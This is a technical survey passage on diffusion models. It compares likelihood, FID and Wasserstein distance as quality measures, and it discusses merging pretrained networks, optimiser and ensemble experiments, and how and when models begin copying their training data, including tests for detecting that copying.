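A diffusion model's sampler generates an image by starting from pure noise. At each of many steps, the trained network predicts the noise in the current image and the sampler removes part of it. The standard sampler, used in the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), also adds a little fresh noise at each step. A deterministic sampler, which follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE), adds none.

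Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise relative to the image's original contrast, so that $\sigma^2=(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t$ in the notation of the first section. Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*, give a likelihood bound that is equivalent to

$$-\log q(x)\;\le\;A+B+\int\mathbb E\,\|\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon_\sigma\|^2\,\frac{d\sigma}{\sigma},$$

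where $\hat\varepsilon_\sigma$ is the network's prediction of the noise $\varepsilon$. $A$ is the cost of recovering exact pixel values from the least noisy image, and $B$ measures how far the noisiest image is from pure noise. Neither depends on the network, so training affects only the integral, which is a weighted sum of denoising losses.

The factor $d\sigma/\sigma$ gives every doubling of the noise the same weight. The range from 1 to 2 grey levels (out of 256), where the noise is practically invisible, counts as much as the range from 64 to 128.

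The ODE sampler has its own distribution, whose likelihood can differ from this bound. Lu, Zheng and colleagues proved in *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) that minimising the ordinary denoising loss is not enough to maximise the ODE's likelihood.

### The usual training weights

DDPM's usual loss gives equal weight to each of 1,000 noise levels, which are spaced unevenly. In the standard schedule, the noise takes five steps to double from 2.5 to 5 grey levels and more than 110 steps to double from 64 to 128. The usual loss therefore gives the second doubling over twenty times as much weight as the first, while the likelihood bound weights them equally.

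Esfandiari and colleagues attribute the good samples from such training to this emphasis. At high noise only the broad structure of an image is recognisable, so the network's predictions at that stage determine what the image will show, and later steps fill in texture.

Changing the weights alone can reverse a ranking. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* lists two versions of the W-PCDM model trained on CIFAR-10. With weights designed for likelihood, it scored 2.35 bits per dimension and an FID of 6.23. With weights from EDM, a diffusion model designed for image quality, the FID improved to 2.42, but the likelihood worsened to 10.31 bits per dimension, which is worse than the 8 bits from uniform guessing.

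### An error in fine detail and an error in brightness

A Gaussian example shows how large the conflict can be. Suppose that the fine detail of real images has a standard deviation of 1/256 in each of 3,072 coordinates, with pixels between 0 and 1, and that the model's has 2/256. Everything else about the model is right. The formulas from the section on real NVP give

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=3072\left(\tfrac18-\tfrac12+\ln2\right)\approx977\ \text{nats},\qquad W_2=\frac{\sqrt{3072}}{256}\approx0.22 .$$

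The KL divergence is 0.46 bits per dimension, which is a large difference between image models. The W2 distance corresponds to a root-mean-square change of one grey level per coordinate, which would be too small to see.

Now suppose a second model gets the fine detail right but produces too little variety in brightness. Overall brightness has a standard deviation of 0.18 among real images but only 0.09 among the model's images. All the coordinates brighten or darken together, so the error lies along a single direction, where the standard deviation is about 5 instead of about 10.

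| Error | KL divergence | Bits per dimension | W2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine detail twice as strong as it should be | 977 nats | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Brightness varies half as much as it should | 0.81 nats | 0.0004 | 5.0 |

The first error is about 1,200 times worse than the second when measured by likelihood, but the second is 23 times worse when measured by W2, and people would notice the second in a set of images.

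The two errors also affect denoising at different noise levels. In a direction where the data have standard deviation $s$ and the model has $r$, the model's squared error in predicting the noise exceeds the lowest possible error by

$$e^2(\sigma)=\frac{\sigma^2(r^2-s^2)^2}{(r^2+\sigma^2)^2(s^2+\sigma^2)} .$$

Integrating this with the weight $d\sigma/\sigma$ gives exactly the KL divergence. For the error in fine detail, 99% of the divergence comes from noise with a standard deviation below 5 grey levels, where the standard DDPM schedule has eight of its 1,000 steps. For the error in brightness, about 95% comes from noise with a standard deviation greater than the whole range of pixel values.

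### One network for structure and another for detail

If the conflict comes from errors at different noise levels, a model that uses a suitable network at each level should do well on both likelihood and sample quality. Esfandiari and colleagues tested this by combining two networks that other groups had already trained, with no further training. EDM removes noise down to a chosen level, and VDM, a diffusion model trained for likelihood, removes the rest.

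The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with the ODE sampler. The switching points are converted to grey levels.

| Noise at which VDM takes over | Bits per dimension | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Never (EDM alone) | 3.21 | 2.02 |
| 0.5 grey levels | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| 1.5 grey levels | 2.69 | 2.03 |
| 4.5 grey levels | 2.63 | 2.01 |
| 14 grey levels | 2.62 | 2.14 |
| 41 grey levels | 2.62 | 2.82 |
| From the start (VDM alone) | 2.64 | 9.37 |

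Using VDM only for noise below 4.5 grey levels recovers the whole likelihood advantage, about 1,800 bits per image, and leaves the FID unchanged. Using it at higher noise as well makes the FID much worse but hardly changes the likelihood. This strongly supports the explanation based on noise levels, because the networks stay the same.

On 32-by-32-pixel ImageNet photographs, the best combination matched VDM's likelihood of 3.72 bits per dimension and had an FID of 6.58, better than either network alone (7.38 for EDM and 9.85 for VDM). The best switching point was different, at about 41 grey levels, and Esfandiari and colleagues had to try several to find it. Their results show that a model can have both good likelihood and good FID, even though training for one often harms the other.

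### Loss gaps at different noise levels

A denoising loss is hard to interpret on its own because even a perfect network has a positive loss. In *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025) estimated the lowest possible loss so that they could subtract it from a network's actual loss.

For a finite training set, the best prediction of the original image from a noisy image $y$ is an average of the training images, with each image $x_n$ weighted in proportion to $e^{-\|y-x_n\|^2/2\sigma^2}$. At low noise, nearly all the weight is on the original image, and the lowest possible loss is close to zero. Above a critical noise level, which depends on the data set, noisy versions of different images begin to overlap and this loss rises quickly. At very high noise, the loss approaches the total variance of the data.

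On CIFAR-10, most of the models compared had their largest gaps at intermediate noise. Models that predicted the noise directly also had large errors at high noise, which were associated with poor FIDs. Among the four models that fitted high noise well, a larger gap went with a better FID around the critical noise level but a worse FID at somewhat lower noise. A total loss that adds these regions together can therefore rank the models wrongly.

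A correlation across four models is weak evidence, but Xu, Luo and colleagues also tested the idea by changing the training. They gave more weight to the region just below the critical level and trained more often at levels with a large remaining gap. For flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, FID improved from 2.24 to 2.03 on CIFAR-10 and from 3.06 to 2.29 on 64-by-64 ImageNet. For EDM, it improved less, from 1.98 to 1.94 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.44 to 2.25 on ImageNet.

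The gap is measured against the best possible loss on the training images, which a network could reach only by memorising them, so the goal is not a gap of zero.

### Seven optimisers with nearly the same loss

An optimiser is the rule that uses the gradient of the loss to update a network's weights. In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) compared seven optimisers on CelebA faces at 64 by 64 pixels, using the same network, data and loss for each. They gave each optimiser the same budget for choosing its settings, then ran three full training runs with different random seeds. They computed FID from 50,000 generated images.

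Across the seven optimisers, the denoising losses on held-out images differed by only 1.8% from best to worst, while the FIDs ranged from 6.3 to 15.3. Ranking the optimisers by loss and by FID gave the same order for 9 of the 21 pairs and the opposite order for 12, a Kendall correlation of −0.14. SOAP had the lowest loss but only the fourth-best FID (10.5), and Schedule-Free AdamW came third on loss and last on FID.

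The lowest possible loss explains part of this. If most of the loss is unavoidable, a 1.8% difference in the total can be a large difference in the part that training can reduce. But subtracting this minimum from every loss would not change their order, so it cannot explain the negative correlation. With seven optimisers, a correlation of −0.14 is also consistent with no relation or a moderate positive one. The experiment does show that losses this close do not predict FID.

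Unequal weighting of noise levels may explain the divergence on CelebA, where the models were trained with the usual DDPM loss. It is a less complete explanation for the same benchmark's results on molecules, where the training loss was itself a likelihood bound. These models generated text descriptions of small molecules by repeatedly replacing random symbols. Bolatov and colleagues compared the bound with the Fréchet ChemNet Distance, which is calculated like FID but uses features from a network trained on chemistry. The rank correlation was −0.43, and Schedule-Free AdamW had the worst likelihood and the best Fréchet distance. The seven likelihoods were again very close, with perplexities between 2.066 and 2.085.

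### Averaging several networks

Averaging the predictions of several networks reliably lowers the denoising loss. For predictions $s_1,\dots,s_K$ with average $\bar s$, and any target $y$,

$$\|\bar s-y\|^2=\frac1K\sum_{k}\|s_k-y\|^2-\frac1K\sum_{k}\|s_k-\bar s\|^2 .$$

The last term is the disagreement between the networks. The loss of the average prediction is therefore never higher than the networks' average loss, and it is lower whenever they disagree.

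Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, tested whether this improves the images. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and averaged their predictions at every sampling step. They did the same with four networks on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs. They computed FID from 10,000 images, which gives higher values than the usual 50,000.

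| | Denoising loss, CIFAR-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 | FID, FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, on average | 0.0284 | 4.79 | 24.20 |
| Best single network | 0.0282 | 4.65 | 21.7 |
| Average of their predictions | 0.0280 | 4.98 | 23.44 |
| One network picked at random for each image | – | 4.93 | 20.36 |

Averaging lowered the loss and improved the likelihood, but on CIFAR-10 it made the FID slightly worse. On FFHQ, the averaged model beat the typical network but not the best one. Picking a network at random for each image gave the best FID on FFHQ, perhaps because it preserved the differences between the networks' images.

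The choice of noise weights cannot explain the CIFAR-10 result, because the identity above holds separately at every noise level. Averaging therefore did not improve the predictions at some levels at the expense of others. The problem must arise as the predictions are turned into finished images. Razafindralambo and colleagues found that when they added small random errors to a network's predictions, FID changed erratically even where the denoising loss barely changed. The direction of an error matters as well as its size, because the sampler feeds each result into the next step.

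### Upper bounds on W2

Despite these results, a small enough denoising loss guarantees a small W2 under suitable conditions. Kwon, Fan and Lee (2022) proved in *Score-based Generative Modeling Secretly Minimizes the Wasserstein Distance* that W2 is at most a constant times the square root of the training loss, plus a fixed offset.

The usual argument compares a perfect sampler with the learned one:

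1. Start both from the same noise and give them the same random numbers. The average squared distance between their final images is the cost of one transport plan, so it is at least the squared W2.
2. At each step, the network's error pushes the two images apart.
3. Once they are apart, the samplers respond to different images. If the score, which is the slope of the log-density, changes quickly from one image to another, this can make the gap grow even if the network makes no further errors.

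Koike (2026), in *Wasserstein bounds for denoising diffusion probabilistic models via the Föllmer process*, gives a recent version for DDPM. Let $e(\sigma)$ be the root-mean-square difference between the network's noise prediction and the best possible one. After a change of variables, Koike's bound has the form

$$W_2\;\le\;e^{\Lambda}\left(\text{starting error}+\text{step error}+4\int_0^\infty\frac{e(\sigma)}{1+\sigma^2}\,d\sigma\right).$$

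The step error comes from using a finite number of steps, and $\Lambda$ measures how quickly the score changes, added up over the whole process.

The integral in the Wasserstein bound gives a doubling of the noise near $\sigma=0.02$ (5 grey levels) about 1/25 of the weight it gives a doubling near $\sigma=1$, whereas the likelihood bound weights the two equally. The Wasserstein bound's weighting is therefore closer to that of DDPM's usual loss.

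The factor $e^{\Lambda}$ makes the guarantee weak for images. If the data are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1/256 in even one direction, $e^{\Lambda}$ is at least 65,536. Koike also states a simpler bound based only on the curvature of the data's log-density, in which the corresponding factor is at least $e^{65{,}535}$. Koike did not try to make the constants as small as possible, and the true W2 can be far below either bound. With factors this large, the model with the lower loss can have either the smaller or the larger W2.

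Other terms can also be large. *Diffusion Flow Matching* (2026) proves a similar bound for a related type of model. The step error in that bound grows with the dimension $d$ as $d^{3/2}$, compared with $\sqrt d$ in Koike's bound. For 3,072 dimensions, these factors are about 170,000 and 55.

Many of these theorems also assume that the network is accurate on the images the sampler produces, whereas training measures its accuracy on noisy versions of real images. Koike points out that guarantees based on the training error usually need additional assumptions about how smoothly the learned score varies. Without them, a small error early in sampling could lead to images unlike any in training, on which the denoising loss does not measure the network's accuracy.

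Koike proved that, under similar smoothness conditions, the distribution of DDPM's samples satisfies the log-Sobolev inequality. Otto and Villani's theorem implies that this distribution also satisfies the W2 inequality from the section on constructed models, so a small enough KL divergence guarantees a small W2. The fine-detail example is consistent with this guarantee, which allows W2 to be small while the KL divergence is large.

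### FID and the Wasserstein distance between images

The experiments on optimisers, loss gaps and merged networks measured FID, so they do not show how the models would rank by the Wasserstein distance between images. *Wasserstein Convergence of Score-based Generative Models under Semiconvexity and Discontinuous Gradients* (2025) gives FID's connection to W2 as one reason for proving W2 bounds. However, the bounds concern distances between the data points themselves, not between network features. If the feature network never changes its output by more than $K$ times the change in the pixels, then

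$$\sqrt{\mathrm{FID}}\;\le\;K\,W_2(p,q).$$

A very small pixel W2 therefore guarantees a small FID, but $K$ can be large because small changes to pixels can greatly alter a network's features. The pixel W2 can be large even when the FID is small.

Pixel distance may be less useful than feature distance for judging images. In *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025) tried to detect poor images by slightly varying a model's weights and measuring how much the output changed. They could identify many of the poor images when they measured the change in features from CLIP, an image network, but the change in pixels was uninformative.

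The change in pixel W2 for the merged model can be bounded without measuring it. If they start from the same noise, EDM alone and the version that switches at 4.5 grey levels follow the same path until the switch. The ODE sampler then moves each image by a root-mean-square distance of about 4.5 grey levels per coordinate, assuming that both networks predict noise of roughly the right size. The two finished images are therefore at most about 9 grey levels per coordinate apart, and the models' W2 distances from the data differ by at most about 2 on the 0–1 pixel scale. The real difference is probably much smaller, since both networks remove mostly the same noise. The merged model thus gained 1,800 bits per image with a limited change in W2, as in the fine-detail example.

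Razafindralambo and colleagues measured a Wasserstein distance on tabular data. They replaced the neural network with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and generated new rows for the Iris data set, which contains four measurements of each of 150 flowers. Averaging the trees' predictions gave a clearly larger distance from the test data than using the prediction with the largest absolute value for each variable. On CIFAR-10, the largest-prediction rule had a higher denoising loss than averaging and a much worse FID, at 7.88.

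They suggest that averaging underestimates the noise in the flower data, because the averaged predictions varied less than the real noise. But even a perfect denoiser's predictions vary less than the noise, for the same reason that the best guess in image restoration varies less than the originals. The smaller variation alone therefore doesn't show that the averaged forest was a poor denoiser. The test sets were also small, and the sampling floor can affect which rule appears closer to the data.

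## Diffusion models as they begin to copy their training data

A diffusion model that exactly minimised its training loss on a finite training set could generate only copies of the training images. Networks approach this minimum gradually during training, and the test loss, the distances between distributions and the results of direct tests for copying change at different times as they do.

### Why the lowest training loss means copying

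The best denoiser for a finite training set predicts an average of the training images, weighted by how close each one is to the noisy image. At very high noise the weights are nearly equal, so the prediction is close to the average of the whole training set. As the noise falls, the weight concentrates on the nearest training image.

The sampler settles on one training image while the noise is still strong. For example, two greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels that differ by a root mean square of 0.2 per pixel are a distance of 6.4 apart. If the noisy image is one of them plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, half the range from black to white, the other image's weight is typically about $e^{-82}$ times as large. Once the noise is gone, the output is exactly the training image the sampler settled on. The result is the stored-images model from an earlier section with no noise added,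 and its test log-likelihood is minus infinity.

In ordinary regression, a large network can fit its training data perfectly and still predict well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. In *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) proved that a diffusion model cannot both overfit and generalise well unless the number of training examples grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

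*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) traced the difference to the number of noisy versions of each training image that the network sees, often more than a thousand. In a simplified model, overfitting was harmless with one noisy version per image but became harmful with two or more, because the solution that training favours moves towards the copying denoiser.

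### Copying time and the size of the training set

Training usually stops long before a real network reaches this minimum. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how long copying takes to begin. They trained networks with about four million parameters on 128 to 32,768 greyscale CelebA faces at 32 by 32 pixels. At intervals during training they generated 10,000 images, calculated the FID against 10,000 test images, and counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. They also tracked the training and test losses at one low noise level.

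The FID reached its lowest level after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. The models began to copy training images after about 300 steps per image in the set, which is roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and 10 million for 32,768. The period in which a model generates good new images therefore gets longer as the training set grows. By these figures, it exists only for training sets of more than about 330 images.

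Bonnaire and colleagues found that the delay grows linearly with the size of the training set even when every update uses the whole set, so it is not explained by the network seeing each image less often in a given number of steps. They attribute the delay to the copying denoiser's predictions, which at low noise change abruptly between one training image's neighbourhood and the next. Neural networks tend to learn gradual variation first, and the gradual part of the copying denoiser is close to the denoiser for the true distribution. A network therefore learns to approximate the true denoiser before it learns to copy.

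The test loss started to rise some time before copies appeared. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) likewise distinguishes overfitting the loss from copying examples, since a model can overfit the loss and still generate new images.

### Distances that fell, rose and fell again

The linear growth suggests that for large data sets, copying would take longer than any reasonable training run. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, therefore consider it largely settled why large models rarely copy, and ask what a model learns before copying begins. They needed an experiment in which a model would first generate reasonable new images and later copy, and chose subsets of CIFAR-10 with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 images. The networks had between 3 million and 201 million parameters. During training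 they tracked four quantities:

- the denoising loss on training images and on 5,120 test images;
- a copying score, the share of generated images whose similarity to some training image exceeds 0.6 according to SSCD, a network trained to detect copied pictures;
- the sliced Wasserstein distance between Inception features of 2,000 generated images and of real images;
- the FID.

The researchers calculated both distances against the training images and again against the test images. Based on earlier work, they expected the training and test losses to fall together until copying began and then separate, and they expected the distances to follow the same pattern.

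In a representative run with 2,048 images, however, both the sliced distance and the FID fell, rose, and fell again, whether measured against training or test images. The loss had no matching rise and fall. For part of the run, the model had a low training loss but generated a distribution far from the data. Marion and Wu call the pattern a double descent, after a similar curve in supervised learning, but the explanation for that curve would require the training and test results to diverge, and here they moved together.

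The cause of the double descent is still unknown. Marion and Wu suspected that the network learns to remove strong and weak noise at different speeds, but they found no meaningful pattern when they split the loss by noise level. They did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet. The double descent does appear in Bonnaire and colleagues' FID curves for CelebA, most clearly with 1,024 images, although they do not discuss it.

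Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) offer one possible explanation in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*. In models trained on 10,000 CelebA faces, they found a phase just before copying in which the output contained too many common features and too few rare ones. The FID rose during this phase in a model with 63 million parameters, but did not reveal it in one with 109 million. In artificial strings with known rules, the rule frequencies also moved away from the correct ones as copying began. Such shifts could temporarily raise the distance, but nobody has tested whether they did so on CIFAR-10.

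A related peak in FID occurs on ImageNet when the size of the training set varies instead of the training time. In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) trained models of four sizes on 10 to 100,000 ImageNet images. While the training sets were small enough for the models to copy, the FID improved as the sets grew, because more copied images cover more of the distribution. Just above the size at which copying stopped, the FID got worse and the generated images were new but blurred, so near this transition a model that copies can have a better FID than one that has stopped copying. With still more data, the FID improved again.

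Marion and Wu's other runs show why a distance cannot replace a copying score. Larger training sets delayed copying and lowered the best distance reached before it began. Larger networks also lowered the best distance, but they began to copy sooner.

### Why training and test distances nearly agree

Marion and Wu explain the close agreement between training and test distances by the triangle inequality. Let $G$ be the generated images, $T$ the training images and $S$ the test images, and let $W$ be any distance that satisfies the inequality, such as the sliced Wasserstein distance. Going from $G$ to $S$ by way of $T$ cannot be shorter than going directly, and the same holds with $S$ and $T$ exchanged:

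$$W(G,S)\le W(G,T)+W(T,S),\qquad W(G,T)\le W(G,S)+W(T,S).$$

Together these give

$$\big|\,W(G,T)-W(G,S)\,\big|\;\le\;W(T,S).$$

For any model, the two distances can therefore differ by at most the distance between the training and test sets. This bound is small for sliced distances. Along a direction in which the data are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, two samples of 2,000 points each are on average about 0.04 apart in W1.

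A model that copies the training set exactly has the largest gap the inequality allows, and it still does well on the test set. If all three sets are the same size, the scores are:

| Model | Distance to training set | Distance to test set | Test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model, new images | About $W(T,S)$ | About $W(T,S)$ | Best possible |
| Exact copier | 0 | $W(T,S)$ | Minus infinity |

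On the test set, the distance cannot tell the copier from the perfect model, while the log-likelihood separates them completely.

The inequality limits the gap tightly only when $W(T,S)$ is small. In many dimensions, the full Wasserstein distance between two finite samples is large even when both come from the same distribution, so $W(T,S)$ is large and the gap can be too. In 2017, researchers evaluated real NVP models with a trained critic and found a clear difference between training and test images.

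FID is a squared distance, so only its square root satisfies the triangle inequality. If the FID between training and test images is 1, and a model's FID is 25 against the training images, its FID against the test images can be anywhere from 16 to 36.

The argument also assumes that both comparisons use the same generated examples. Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, trained a model to generate 3D shapes from text. They compared shapes generated from training descriptions with the training set, and shapes generated from test descriptions with the test set. The Fréchet distance to the test set levelled off after about 200,000 steps, while the distance to the training set kept falling as copying increased. They conclude that the training distance, although more common in published work, is an unreliable measure of quality.

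Other measures of sample quality can also improve when a model copies its training data. In *Carré du champ flow matching*, Bamberger, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained flow-matching models on 40 to 200 points from a laser scan of Mount Rainier and measured how far generated points lay from the true surface. Longer training brought the generated points closer to the surface, but largely by moving them onto the training points, so generalisation to test data got worse. In a simpler test with eight training points on each of two circles, the model had only just learned the smaller circle when it was already copying points on the larger, sparser one. An average over a whole data set can hide copying that occurs in only part of it.

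### How many examples make copying harmless

Exact copies of a large enough training set would be as good as new examples, since the set would contain something close to everything. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, calculate how large it would have to be for W2. Let $p$ be the data distribution in $d$ dimensions, here a mixture of Gaussians that vary in every direction, and let $\hat p_N$ be the distribution that draws at random from $N$ training examples. With constants $C_0$ and $C_1$, known results give

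$$\mathbb E\,W_2(p,\hat p_N)\le C_0N^{-1/2d},\qquad W_2(p,\hat p_N)\ge C_1N^{-2/d}.$$

If $N=e^{d\ln d}=d^{\,d}$, the upper bound is $C_0/\sqrt d$, which goes to zero as the dimension $d$ grows, so a model that copies its training data becomes indistinguishable in W2 from a perfect model. If $N$ grows only as a fixed power of $d$, the lower bound stays above a positive constant, so the two remain distinguishable.

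For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, $d$ is 3,072, and $d^{\,d}$ has more than 10,000 digits. Increasing $N$ from 1 to 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, lowers the factor $N^{-2/d}$ by less than 1%. Real images probably vary in far fewer directions, so these figures overstate how many examples are needed, but even $d=20$ gives about $10^{26}$.

The calculation compares the copier with the true distribution, which is unavailable in practice. A distance measured against a finite test set does not reveal the difference, as the table above shows.

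### When the test loss improves as copying begins

Since the test loss reacts to copying, a common rule is to stop training when the loss reaches its minimum. In experiments by Garnier-Brun and colleagues, generated images were already moving towards the training data before that point.

They trained networks on separate sets of 1,024 greyscale CelebA faces. The images that two networks generated from the same noise were most alike before the test loss reached its minimum. Near that minimum, some images closely resembled training faces without reproducing them. At every stage, the nearest-neighbour test with the threshold of one third classed fewer than one in a thousand images as copies on average.

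The explanation is that the test loss averages over errors in all directions. Garnier-Brun and colleagues show this for a loss on discrete data, and the same argument works for squared error. Let $x$ be a clean image, $x^*$ the best prediction given its noisy version, and $D$ the network's prediction. Then

$$\mathbb E\|x-D\|^2=\mathbb E\|x-x^*\|^2+\mathbb E\|x^*-D\|^2-2\,\mathbb E\big[(x-x^*)\cdot(D-x^*)\big].$$

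On new images the last term is zero, because $x-x^*$ averages to zero for any given noisy image. On training images, the network can lower its loss by moving $D$ from $x^*$ towards the training image itself. The test loss keeps falling as long as $D$ gets closer to $x^*$ overall, even if more and more of the remaining error points towards training images.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues tested this on artificial sequences with a known hierarchical structure. The networks first learned coarse patterns, which were the same whichever training set they used. When the data were too few to determine the finer patterns, the networks approximated them from the examples they had. This improved predictions on new data but also made the output depend on the training set. With 5,000 sequences, the two effects occurred together for a long phase of training, while with 70,000 the dependence on the training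 set was negligible. At the minimum of the test loss for 12,000 sequences, a network was more likely to recover the original from a noisy training sequence than from a noisy new one. Stopping training at this minimum may therefore not be enough where privacy matters.

The test loss can also get worse while generated images continue to improve by another measure. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, studied EDM and its successor EDM2 on CIFAR and ImageNet. At each noise level, they calculated how much the denoising error on validation images exceeded the error on training images, as a fraction of the training error. This gap grew with training time and model size, and was largest at intermediate noise. At very high noise, the best prediction for any input is close to the average of the training set, and at very low noise, the input already shows nearly all of the clean image.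 In between, a network that has fitted individual training images denoises them clearly better than new images. With long enough training, the validation error at intermediate noise began to rise.

Kaiser and Kollmann then used DINOv2 features to compare real images with the network's predictions from partly denoised images taken during generation. Similarity to validation images did not fall with longer training, but similarity to training images grew faster. A reader who checked only the validation error would conclude that the model was deteriorating, while one who checked only the similarity to validation images would miss the shift towards the training set. However, the validation error comes from real images with noise added, and the similarities come from images that the model was generating.

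Urfin and colleagues report a related conflict between test loss and FID across networks of different sizes. When they stopped training each network at its lowest test loss, that loss fell steadily as the networks grew, but the FID still rose and then fell. They suggest that stopping at the lowest FID instead would remove the peak.

### Direct tests for copying

The nearest-neighbour ratio is a generated image's distance to its closest training image divided by its distance to the second-closest. For a new image the two distances are usually similar, so the ratio is near 1, while for a copy it is near 0. Dividing by the second distance avoids choosing an absolute threshold for each data set. The test fails if the training set contains duplicates, because a copy is then equally close to two images. With pixel distances, it can also miss a slightly shifted copy. Marion and Wu's SSCD score uses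 a network's features instead, so it depends on which images have similar features in that network.

Neither test detects a general drift towards the training data, such as Garnier-Brun and colleagues found. For this, they compared the whole distribution of nearest-neighbour distances with the one expected from new data. Pu and colleagues used a simpler version based on ranks. They measured the distance from each of $n$ generated and $n$ test shapes to its nearest training shape. If $U$ is the number of pairs, out of $n^2$, in which the generated shape is farther from the training set than the test shape, the standard score is

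$$Z_U=\frac{U-n^2/2}{\sqrt{n^2(2n+1)/12}} .$$

A negative score means generated shapes tend to be closer to the training set than real, unseen shapes are. With 100 chairs in each group, one early model scored −7.02, meaning the generated chair was closer in about 79% of pairs. A more recent model, Michelangelo, scored 9.25. Scores are comparable only when the groups are the same size. In another experiment, with 2,500 shapes in each group, a score of −5.60 meant the generated shape was closer in only about 55% of pairs.

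The choice of distance can reverse the result. The score of −5.60 came from a distance based on the shapes' silhouettes. The same model scored 2.49 with SSCD features and 15.70 with DINOv2 features, neither of which suggests copying. Pu and colleagues had checked seven distances by hand on 133 generated shapes, and the silhouette distance found the matching training shape most often. A positive score does not prove good generalisation, because badly formed shapes are also far from the training set. Pu and colleagues therefore compare scores only between models with similar test Fréchet distances.

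Pai and colleagues measure dependence on the training set without looking for copies. They train several models on different sets and estimate the model information $I$, which is how much a generated image reveals about which model produced it. They proved that

$$\text{share of copies}\;\le\;\text{share expected from models trained on other data}+\sqrt{1-e^{-I}} ,$$

where both shares are averages over possible training sets. With $I=0.01$ nats, the last term is 0.10, and with $I=1$ it is already 0.80, so the guarantee is useful only when the information is very small. Four models were enough for a stable estimate, but training four models is expensive for anyone who wants to test a single large one.

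Copying can also affect parts of an example before it affects the whole. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues estimated partial copying in their artificial strings as

$$\lambda=\frac{P-P_{\text{fair}}}{1-P_{\text{fair}}},$$

where $P$ is the share of generated fragments that occur in the training set, and $P_{\text{fair}}$ is the share that would occur there by chance if the model had learned the rules perfectly. This measure rose before any complete string was a copy, and it rose first for common fragments. All the training strings were different, so removing duplicates from a data set does not prevent this. The calculation requires knowing every valid fragment, which is possible for artificial strings but not for photographs.
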